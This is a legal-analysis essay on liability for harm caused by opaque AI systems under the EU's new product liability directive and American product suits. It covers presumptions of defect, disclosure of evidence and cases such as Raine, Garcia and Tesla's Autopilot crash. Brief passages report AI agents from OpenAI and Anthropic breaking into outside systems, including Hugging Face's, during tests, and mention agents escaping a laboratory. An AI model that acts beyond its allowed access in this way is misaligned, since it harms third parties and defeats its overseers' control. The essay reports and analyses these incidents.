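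This reply may not help OpenAI much in court. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, it was foreseeable. OpenAI has a better case if they identified it only afterwards, but Pusateri's statement does not establish when they did. Showing that competitors were equally exposed would not be a complete defence either. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs at the time had none either. The new safeguards suggest that OpenAI could have done more, but American courts generally do not let a claimant use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because that would discourage people from making improvements.

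Bonta has anticipated the argument that the agents acted on their own. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him as rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". His harder task is to show what people at OpenAI knew and when, and he alleges that the company has answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts the 80 incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it disclosed publicly. Rane's paradox applies to the figure of 80 too, because a company that had never looked for such incidents would have had none to acknowledge.

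## European product liability when the defect cannot be traced

Someone who sues a manufacturer under European product liability law must prove that a defect in the product caused her damage. She does not have to show what anyone at the company knew or foresaw, which is the hard part of California's case against OpenAI. But if the product uses a neural network, her expert may be unable to identify a fault even with every file the company owns, as in the robot accidents that Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagined.

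The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces EU product liability rules from 1985. It leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult. The directive never uses the phrase "black box", but Recital 48 describes the problem with the example of a claimant who would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" to prove her case.

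### Software as a product

Under the 1985 rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Article 4 now lists it as one. According to recital 13, this includes AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet. The recital also treats the developer as the manufacturer. People who share free and open-source software outside commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it.

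Information is still not a product under the new rules, which could matter for chatbots. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper publisher was not liable under the old rules for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The maker of a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine might rely on that case. The patient would answer that the program generated the advice, so the fault lies in how the software works. The patient's argument seems stronger, since recital 13 treats software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

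A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the court looks mainly at how the product behaved. Article 7 requires the court to consider any ability to keep learning after the sale, and under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A company therefore gains little here by arguing that nobody could have predicted its system's behaviour. It also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning, and it usually can't argue that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software it still controlled.

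### How a claimant gets the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so she can't demand everything the company has. But the company may have to compile a new document from its records, and the court can require it to present complicated evidence, such as unlabelled sensor readings, in an understandable form if the cost is reasonable.

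Trade secrets require care in disclosure but do not automatically defeat the request. The court can limit who sees the documents and who attends the hearing, or allow only redacted copies. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs it to answer the claim.

Article 9 applies only to the parties to a lawsuit that has begun. Whether a claimant can get evidence earlier, or from someone she is not suing, depends on national law. If the manufacturer bought its AI model from another firm, she may do better to sue both, since the maker of a defective component is also liable.

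### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 contains five presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut.

| Situation | What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The defect |
| Broken safety rule | The product breached a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
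| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The defect |
| Typical damage | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

An exploding glass bottle is the standard example of an obvious malfunction. Some AI failures will be just as obvious, and courts will be able to decide those cases without discussing neural networks.

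The presumption for excessive difficulty is meant for technically or scientifically complex cases. Under Recital 48, judges should consider the complexity of the product, the technology ("such as machine learning"), the data and the causal link. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that difficulty. Nor does she have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder, since that could require the very understanding she lacks.

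A claimant can't establish difficulty just by calling the product AI. The manufacturer can dispute the difficulty, for instance by showing that its software follows a short list of rules or that a log is enough to establish what happened. A points system like the one behind CK's credit score would probably not qualify. Even a claimant who establishes difficulty must also show that a defect is likely, so she loses if she can show only that she was hurt and that the machine was a black box.

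### A fall on a cobbled street

Suppose a woman buys an electric bicycle in 2027. A small neural network uses readings from sensors in the pedals, brakes and frame to set how much power the motor adds. On a cobbled street the bicycle shoots forward as she slows for a crossing, and she falls and breaks her wrist. The manufacturer thinks she pressed a pedal by mistake. She has a medical report, a witness and complaints from two other riders, which should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose its logs, its test reports and the software version she was using.

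If the manufacturer complies, the log shows that the motor went to full power just after she touched the brake. The pedal sensor recorded a hard push at the same moment, which could have come from her foot or from the cobbles shaking the sensor. Her expert replays the recorded readings through the same software. When he filters out the shaking, the motor barely helps, so the shaking affected the motor's output. But he can't explain how the network weighed it, and he can't prove that her foot was still.

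In many European courts, this would not be enough. Under the new rules, she argues that proving the defect further is excessively difficult, and that the braking, the replay and the other complaints make a defect likely. If the court agrees, it presumes the defect. A fall is the typical result of a bicycle that accelerates by itself, so the court can also presume that the defect caused hers. The manufacturer can still win, for example with test rides showing that cobbles never produce such a pedal reading.

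Suppose the manufacturer refuses to disclose any evidence, even after the court has offered to restrict access to a few named people. The court then presumes the defect, so the claimant doesn't need the expert's replay to establish it. She must still prove the damage and the causal link, and the two presumptions that could help her prove causation fit this case awkwardly. The presumption about typical damage depends on "the defect in question", but nobody has identified a particular defect. The presumption for excessive difficulty applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", and there has been none. The manufacturer could try to argue that its refusal prevents her from using either. A sensible judge would reply that the presumed defect is the one she alleged, unwanted acceleration, and that a company cannot benefit from disobeying the court.

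A third kind of manufacturer, one that designed the bicycle to keep no log, might be harder to deal with. It has nothing to disclose and has not refused anything. If a safety law required the log, its absence leads to a presumption of defect, according to recital 46. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems. If no law required it, she has only her witness and the other riders' complaints to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer that recorded nothing could then be better off than one that kept careful logs and disclosed them. The court may consider all the circumstances, presumably including the manufacturer's choice to leave out a cheap log, but the Directive doesn't require it to consider that choice.

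### A defect that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance.

The maker of an inscrutable system can use this defence only by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is different from proving that nobody could have explained the system. Even if no researcher could have said how the bicycle's network treats vibration, anyone could have found the defect by riding the bicycle over cobbles a few hundred times. The defence is more plausible for a failure so rare that no reasonable amount of testing would reveal it. Even then, later knowledge may count, because the relevant period lasts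 as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control, including the time during which the manufacturer can still send updates. A company that receives reports of ten similar falls in the first year will struggle to argue in the second that the defect was undiscoverable.

Member states may depart from this defence by keeping existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, provided they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg had such laws under the 1985 rules. A state can also introduce a new exception to the defence, but only for specific categories of product, on public interest grounds and after giving the Commission up to six months to comment.

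Consumer groups expect companies to use the defence more often as AI spreads. Felix Methmann of vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, wants a compensation fund for people who lose their claims because of it. His proposal appears in *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of written opinions given to the German parliament's legal affairs committee. A fund would suit these cases quite well, since the victim has done nothing wrong and the defence applies only when the manufacturer could not have found the problem.

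### Losses and products that the rules leave out

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. The cyclist could claim for her treatment, lost wages and broken phone, but not for the bicycle itself. She could also claim for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it. The Directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

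Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves qualify for compensation under the Directive. That excludes CK's refused phone contract, the air fare that Jake Moffatt overpaid and the job applications that Derek Mobley lost. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not use the Directive merely because ChatGPT called him a murderer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, explaining that a company that sells one under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money that the agent loses. Only human beings can claim, so Hugging Face could not use these rules against OpenAI. Europe has thus made it easier to prove claims for a kind of accident that has rarely come up in disputes over opaque AI so far. These people can still sue under other laws, but the new presumptions don't apply there.

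Under Article 2, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to products from before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covers products from 9 December itself. Austria's draft law avoids this gap by covering everything after 8 December. If the manufacturer first supplied the woman's bicycle in November 2026, she has to use the old rules even if she falls in 2030. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, so courts could apply both sets of rules until well into the 2030s.

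It is harder to say when software went on sale, because a chatbot released in 2024 may have little in common with the version people use in 2027. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and recital 40 includes modifications that come from an AI system's continuous learning. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might well meet that test, but a claimant would need the company's records to show it.

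### Germany on time, Austria late

Member states must change their own laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. The German government presented its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), in February as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. According to Januschewsky, parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October.

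Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October. Consultation ended on 12 November, and on 4 December there was still no government bill. Januschewsky, who was about to start testing the first app he had built for others, advises small developers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

That is good advice, but a late law would cause problems for claimants, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If Austria misses the deadline, a person injured there by a product placed on the market in mid-December would have to sue under the 1988 Act, which the courts would interpret in line with the Directive as far as its wording permits. She might also be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state. The draft law would cover products placed on the market from 9 December onwards, so parliament could still close the gap by passing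 it late.

### Too weak for claimants or too strong for industry

The most important terms in Article 10, "excessive difficulties" and "likely", are undefined. National judges will have to interpret them, and the CJEU may not settle their meaning for years.

How much a claimant gains from the presumption also depends on the national standard of proof. Irish civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. If "likely" means more likely than not, an Irish claimant who shows that a defect is likely has already proved it, and the presumption adds nothing. A German judge normally has to be convinced to a much higher degree, so the same evidence could fail without the presumption and succeed with it. If "likely" can mean less than an even chance, claimants gain everywhere, but the Directive does not specify that it can.

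Manufacturers can do arithmetic too. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the bicycle was defective, and a 60% chance that the defect, if it existed, caused the fall. The chance that a defect caused the fall is then

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36%. The court may still presume both, so the manufacturer would lose a case that it more probably deserved to win. The justification in recital 48 is that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person. This is convincing when a company could explain its product and the customer can't. It's weaker when nobody can explain the product, though one can still say that the company chose to sell it and the customer had no part in designing it.

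German industry has focused its criticism on disclosure. Julian Kulaga of DIHK, the association of German chambers of industry and commerce, told the committee that the rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure. He fears that competitors will use claimants as a front to obtain trade secrets, and that courts will hold failed tests against a company unless it has documented what it changed as a result. He also wrote that a company that discloses too little "loses the case". This overstates the effect, because a court would presume only that the product was defective, and the claimant would still have to establish the damage and the causal link.

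Kulaga's better point is about secrecy. Under the government's bill, at least one person from each side, as well as the lawyers, could see even the most sensitive documents. Anyone who misused them would face a fine of up to €100,000 or up to six months in detention, but a trade secret can easily be worth more than the fine. Kulaga wanted the Austrian method, in which the court can have its own expert examine the material and write a summary without the secrets. He cited CK's case in support, because the CJEU had told Dun & Bradstreet to give its protected information to a court or authority. The cyclist would have to trust the court's expert, as CK may have to trust an official. For evidence as technical as a neural network, that may be reasonable, provided her own expert can question the court's expert.

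Other business groups dislike the wider scope. In its German lobbying register entry, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the main industry federation, BDI, objects to the inclusion of software. The internet industry association eco welcomes uniform European rules in *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), but complains that the law defines neither "software" nor "AI".

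Methmann thinks the bill gives consumers too little. He wants them to be able to get evidence before they sue, from market surveillance authorities as well as manufacturers. Kulaga and colleagues also include his examples of people whose problems were unrelated to opacity. Some suffered severe burns from heated insoles bought through Amazon and Shein. Neither they nor their lawyer could reach the Chinese sellers or identify the manufacturer, so a presumption of defect would not have helped them find anyone to sue.

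### The law that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as negligence. People can bring these claims against a hospital or an employer that uses an AI system, as well as against its maker, and in some countries they can recover losses that product liability leaves out. The Commission argued that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI, which it called the "black box" effect, might make it too difficult or expensive for victims to work out who was liable and to prove it.

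The European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, describes the proposal's two main tools, a rebuttable "presumption of causality" and a power for courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems. The presumption covered only part of the causal chain. Suppose a developer breaks a rule on data quality by training a hospital triage program on records with almost no elderly patients, and the program advises sending home an 80-year-old woman who is having a heart attack. She would have had to prove the breach, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the advice, and prove that the advice harmed her. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the advice, which is the step that happens inside the model. The developer could have rebutted this by showing that a properly trained version gave the same advice.

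The Commission put the proposal on its list of planned withdrawals on 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the decision to JD Vance's attack on European regulation at a summit in Paris that week. The timing suggests a connection, but Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

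Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit big technology companies, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of his political group, welcomed the decision because she thought the proposal flawed and unnecessary. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to revive the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. On 3 December 2025, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected the idea of challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

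### The debate of October 2026

The argument resumed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba as calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house, and that people expect its manufacturer to pay.

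Her comparison helps her case less than it seems to, because the manufacturer of a faulty AI product that sets fire to a house will be liable under the same directive as the maker of the charger, at least for products from after the deadline. Her other demand, for a liability act that also covers testing and development, addresses a real gap. The product rules apply only once a company places a product on the market or puts it into service, and an experimental agent that escapes from a laboratory may never have reached that point. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said in an interview published a few days earlier that members of Parliament thought European businesses were not fully protected from such experiments (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

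Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports her complaint that supporters of more rules live on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the proposal but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability.

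Shortly before the debate, Benifei had answered the argument about the AI Act by saying that fines under it may punish a company but don't compensate anyone. He is right, and Kokalari's rulebook is no substitute for a claim for damages. Her concern about costs is stronger. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner argues in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules add no new duties when a company designs a system, because they apply only after something has gone wrong. But a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them, which is partly the purpose of making it liable.

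Reviving the 2022 proposal would not help much with the incidents that restarted the argument. OpenAI acknowledges that its models got into Hugging Face's systems, so nobody needs a presumption to trace the harm to those models. The dispute is about whether people at OpenAI were careless, which a claimant would still have had to prove under the proposal. It would have been more useful to the 80-year-old patient, who can prove a breach but can't show what effect the breach had inside the model.

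Any new proposal would need the support of the governments that resisted the last one. For now, national law governs fault-based claims, as Baker McKenzie explains, so how much help a claimant gets in proving her case depends on where she sues.

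## American product suits and access to evidence

American claimants have no equivalent of the European presumptions and rely on older rules, made mostly by state courts. Some of these rules let a jury find a product defective even when nobody can say what went wrong inside it.

Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, a design defect if the design makes it unreasonably dangerous, and a marketing defect if its instructions or warnings are inadequate. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) gives an example of a manufacturing defect in AI, in which the design calls for training data from a diverse group of patients but the engineers use data from a homogeneous one. A claimant could prove this from the training records without understanding the model. If the developer trained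 the model as planned, she usually has to argue that the design was defective.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. A jury can decide without an engineer's help that a car should not speed up when the driver brakes. The test suits medical software badly, because few patients know how many tumours a scan-reading program should be expected to miss. Duffourc and Gerke expect most courts to use the risk-utility test, at least in part. In 2010 the South Carolina Supreme Court counted 35 states that used some form of it, out of 46 that recognise strict product liability.

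Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, much as Learned Hand's formula does for carelessness. In many states the claimant must also show a reasonable alternative design that was feasible when the manufacturer sold the product and would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. An expert can run both designs on the same test cases and count the errors without explaining how either works. Duffourc and Gerke think a patient would find it extremely difficult to get and understand the technical information she needs. They are probably right if she proposes a differently built model, but less so if she proposes an extra safeguard around the same one.

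Claimants have less to prove in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, a claimant can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, that uncertainty counts against the manufacturer in California and against the claimant in most other states.

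### Inferring a fault from the accident

Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if a defect ordinarily causes that kind of accident and the claimant has produced enough evidence against other explanations, such as misuse or a bad repair. This has worked for a claim about software. Ida St. John alleged that her Toyota Camry had sped up by itself and crashed. Her expert found flaws in the code that controlled the throttle but could not identify the one responsible. In 2013 a federal judge in California still refused to end the case before trial.

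A working car doesn't accelerate by itself, but a working tumour detector does miss tumours. Suppose that a program misses 6% of tumours when it works as designed and 30% when the developer has installed it wrongly, which happens at one hospital in 20. If it misses a patient's tumour, the chance that her hospital has a faulty installation is

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.06) ≈ 0.21

or 21%, so her own case is not enough to make a fault more likely than not. But if the program missed 6 of the last 20 tumours at her hospital, including hers, the same kind of calculation gives about 93%. She can make a strong case without opening the model, but she needs other patients' results, which the hospital or the developer holds.

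A related rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), lets a jury infer carelessness. Duffourc and Gerke list four conditions for using it against a doctor or hospital, and opaque AI makes most of them harder to meet.

| Condition | Difficulty with opaque medical AI |
|---|---|
| The defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury | The developer, the hospital and the doctor each control part of the system |
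| This kind of injury rarely happens unless someone was careless | Even a well-made program misses some tumours |
| The patient did not contribute to the injury | Little difficulty, unless she gave the system wrong information |
| The defendant is better placed to explain the accident | Perhaps nobody can explain the output, though the developer can still test the system |

Judges also look closely at when jurors may infer negligence. In a case about a motorcycle that tipped over, a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer the rider's negligence unless he proved otherwise, according to Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*.

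### Is an unexplained decision a defect?

Some claimants are beginning to argue that a system is defective because nobody can explain its decisions. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer, describes the theory in CLM, a publication for the insurance and litigation industry. He imagines a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. The engineers can reconstruct what the car did but not why. The claimant could argue that the manufacturer should have used a reasonable alternative design, such as a readable model, a system that recorded the factors behind each decision, or one that handed control to a human whenever its confidence was low.

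Ramos replies that a simpler, interpretable model that misses a tumour is not a reasonable alternative to a complex one that finds it. Rudin's evidence that interpretable models perform just as well comes mostly from tabular data, so it doesn't settle the question for scans, where the answer depends on the models' error rates.

Suppose a hospital group uses an opaque model to read the scans of 10,000 people, 200 of whom have a tumour, and no doctor looks at the scans the model clears. A patient whose tumour the model missed sues the developer. Her expert compares the model with two alternatives that produce the same number of false alarms.

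| Design | Tumours missed | Extra cost | Can anyone state its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opaque model alone | 12 | None | No |
| A readable model alone | 20 | None | Yes |
| The opaque model, with a radiologist reading the 500 cleared scans it was least sure of | 4 | $20,000 | No |

If the patient proposes the readable model, the developer should win, because that model would have missed eight more tumours overall, even if it had caught hers. If she proposes the radiologist, the developer will probably lose, because eight more correct diagnoses would have cost $20,000, or $2,500 each. That design still uses a model nobody can explain. She must show that her scan would have been among the 500, so she needs the confidence score the model gave it or a rerun on the same version.

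An explanation helps when someone can act on it. Suppose instead that the readable model misses only 14 tumours, and that doctors who glance at its reasons notice in five of those cases that it ignored a shadow. The hospital then misses nine tumours, compared with 12 with the opaque model. In this case the lack of an explanation has done harm, so the theory works.

According to Ramos, a claimant would only need to prove that a system that can't explain its decisions is unreasonably dangerous as a whole, not that the particular decision was wrong. This understates what claimants must prove, since they still have to show that the defect caused the injury. He names no case in which a court has accepted the theory. Still, he sensibly advises manufacturers that choose a neural network over a simpler model to record why. A developer that compared the two on real scans can justify its choice to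 a jury much better than one that didn't.

Ramos also points out that American courts traditionally judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer, but some models keep learning from new data after sale. The developer can argue that the model was safe when sold, while the claimant can argue that the developer designed it to change and should have monitored the changes. Ramos says courts have not yet established a clear framework for such cases.

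### Chatbots as products

These tests apply only to products, and American courts disagree on whether software is one. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early case on this question for chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that it provided a service.

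In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations focused on specific design features, such as the lack of a proper age check. A jury can assess that feature without knowing how the model chose its words. The judge did not treat the ideas expressed in the conversations as a product. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

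Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court decided the question. Other judges may decide it differently. One in California held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product. But in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a California judge let a jury consider features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and in March 2026 the jury found for the young woman who sued. The law firm Epstein Becker Green calls that verdict a watershed, whatever happens on appeal.

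Matthew and Maria Raine's suit against OpenAI also focuses on design. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they are right, they can point to existing technology as an alternative design. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations.

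OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". National Law Review suggests that chatbots may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs, because nobody programs a particular answer. That would be a serious problem for a claimant whose alternative design changed how the model picks its words. The Raines can compare ChatGPT with and without a rule that ends the conversation, but they must still prove that ending it would have saved their son.

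On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated their case with about a dozen others so that one court could handle shared discovery (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). He also paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The families' litigation was continuing at the start of December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*), and there seems to be no verdict in *Raine* yet.

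### The crash data in *Benavides*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026).

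The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They did not need to explain how the system's neural networks interpreted the road to make this argument. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

The parties disputed access to a detailed record that the car had made of the crash. Tesla said it did not have the record, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla eventually located that copy and denied hiding it on purpose. The case therefore involved a "nobody kept a record" claim that was wrong, because the company did have a record. Without an expert who could read a damaged computer, the jury might never have learned what the car had detected. Pi and colleagues advise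 people who contest AI systems to document the harm early, and in this case the crucial data had to be recovered from the wrecked car.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

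Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026, it settled a case over the death of a Model S driver whose car hit a fire engine in California in 2023, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. A settlement pays the family sooner, but the public doesn't hear the evidence, and the next claimant may have to fight for the same records.

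American judges can punish a party that withholds evidence, in extreme cases by deciding the whole case against it. That is harsher than the European presumption, which covers only the defect. The parents of a 19-year-old who died in another Tesla crash have asked a Florida court to decide their case this way, saying the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests on the underside of its cars (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). These tests don't involve neural networks, but a company that makes opaque AI can be just as secretive about ordinary engineering.

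### Discovery against UnitedHealth

A class action against the insurer UnitedHealth illustrates what claimants can learn about an AI tool from records of its use, although the case concerns a contract rather than a defective product. The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut short elderly patients' care in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. The program estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing her with earlier patients.

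The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed a refusal won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the program's overall error rate could be lower than 90%. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other 99,800 refusals were mistakes.

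UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and that its medical staff make the decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide their coverage. As in *Mobley v. Workday*, much of the case therefore depends on who really made the decisions.

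The plaintiffs sought evidence beyond their own files about the prediction tool and how it was used. UnitedHealth asked the court to divide discovery into stages, starting with a narrower one, and the court refused in September 2025. The insurer could offer a medical reason for each denial in a handful of files, but an expert with thousands of files can count how often reviewers departed from the tool's prediction.

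If reviewers ended care within a day of the predicted date in 98 cases out of 100, a jury might doubt that they made their own decisions, or it might conclude that the predictions were good. Evidence of internal targets would help the jury choose between these explanations, and the plaintiffs allege that employees had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) warns that companies can use a human supervisor as a shield against liability, even when that person has no real means of correcting the AI. The best evidence of whether that happened here would be records of what the reviewers did and what happened to them when they disagreed with the AI.

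### Patients with nobody to sue

An injured patient may be able to sue a doctor, a hospital and a developer and still recover nothing. Duffourc and Gerke illustrate this with a hypothetical program that reads head scans by itself. No radiologist checks the scans it clears, and it misses something serious. The hospital chose an approved product, trained its staff and followed the instructions, so it was not careless. The developer built the program as planned, complied with the safety rules and warned that it sometimes makes mistakes.

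If the Food and Drug Administration put the program through its strictest review, federal law probably blocks the patient's claim altogether. Most AI devices have so far gone through a lighter review, which doesn't give developers this protection. The developer could also argue that the program, like some medicines, can't be made completely safe but does enough good to justify the risk.

In another of their scenarios, an emergency doctor has to find out quickly why a patient can't breathe. An AI program predicts pneumonia, but the patient has heart failure and gets the wrong treatment. The doctor can argue that relying on an approved tool was reasonable because there was no way to check the program's reasoning. The developer can use the doctor's involvement as a defense too, by invoking the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor doesn't have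 to warn the patient.

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice have only the developer to sue, but their claim may be somewhat stronger. Duffourc and Gerke imagine a man with heartburn and shoulder pain. The chatbot lists acid reflux first and a heart attack second, and tells him to see a doctor as soon as possible. He decides to wait until his afternoon break, but has a heart attack at eleven, before the break. He can argue that a safer design would have declined to offer an individual diagnosis. The chatbot's statement that it is not qualified to diagnose might not protect the developer, since it went on to suggest diagnoses.

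The gap is real, though perhaps narrower than these examples suggest. People at the hospital decided to let software clear scans alone, and a court can judge that decision by the error rates. The same figures can support a claim that the developer should have sent doubtful scans to a radiologist. Some patients will still recover nothing, as was always true of patients whose tumours a careful radiologist missed. Opacity makes their position worse because they may be unable to find out whether somebody should have prevented the miss. Duffourc and Gerke recommend that American lawmakers learn from Europe's evidence rules, which would help with this problem. A patient who can see the hospital's error records has a fair chance of finding out, even if nobody can explain why the software cleared her scan.

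## Audits, records and inspection

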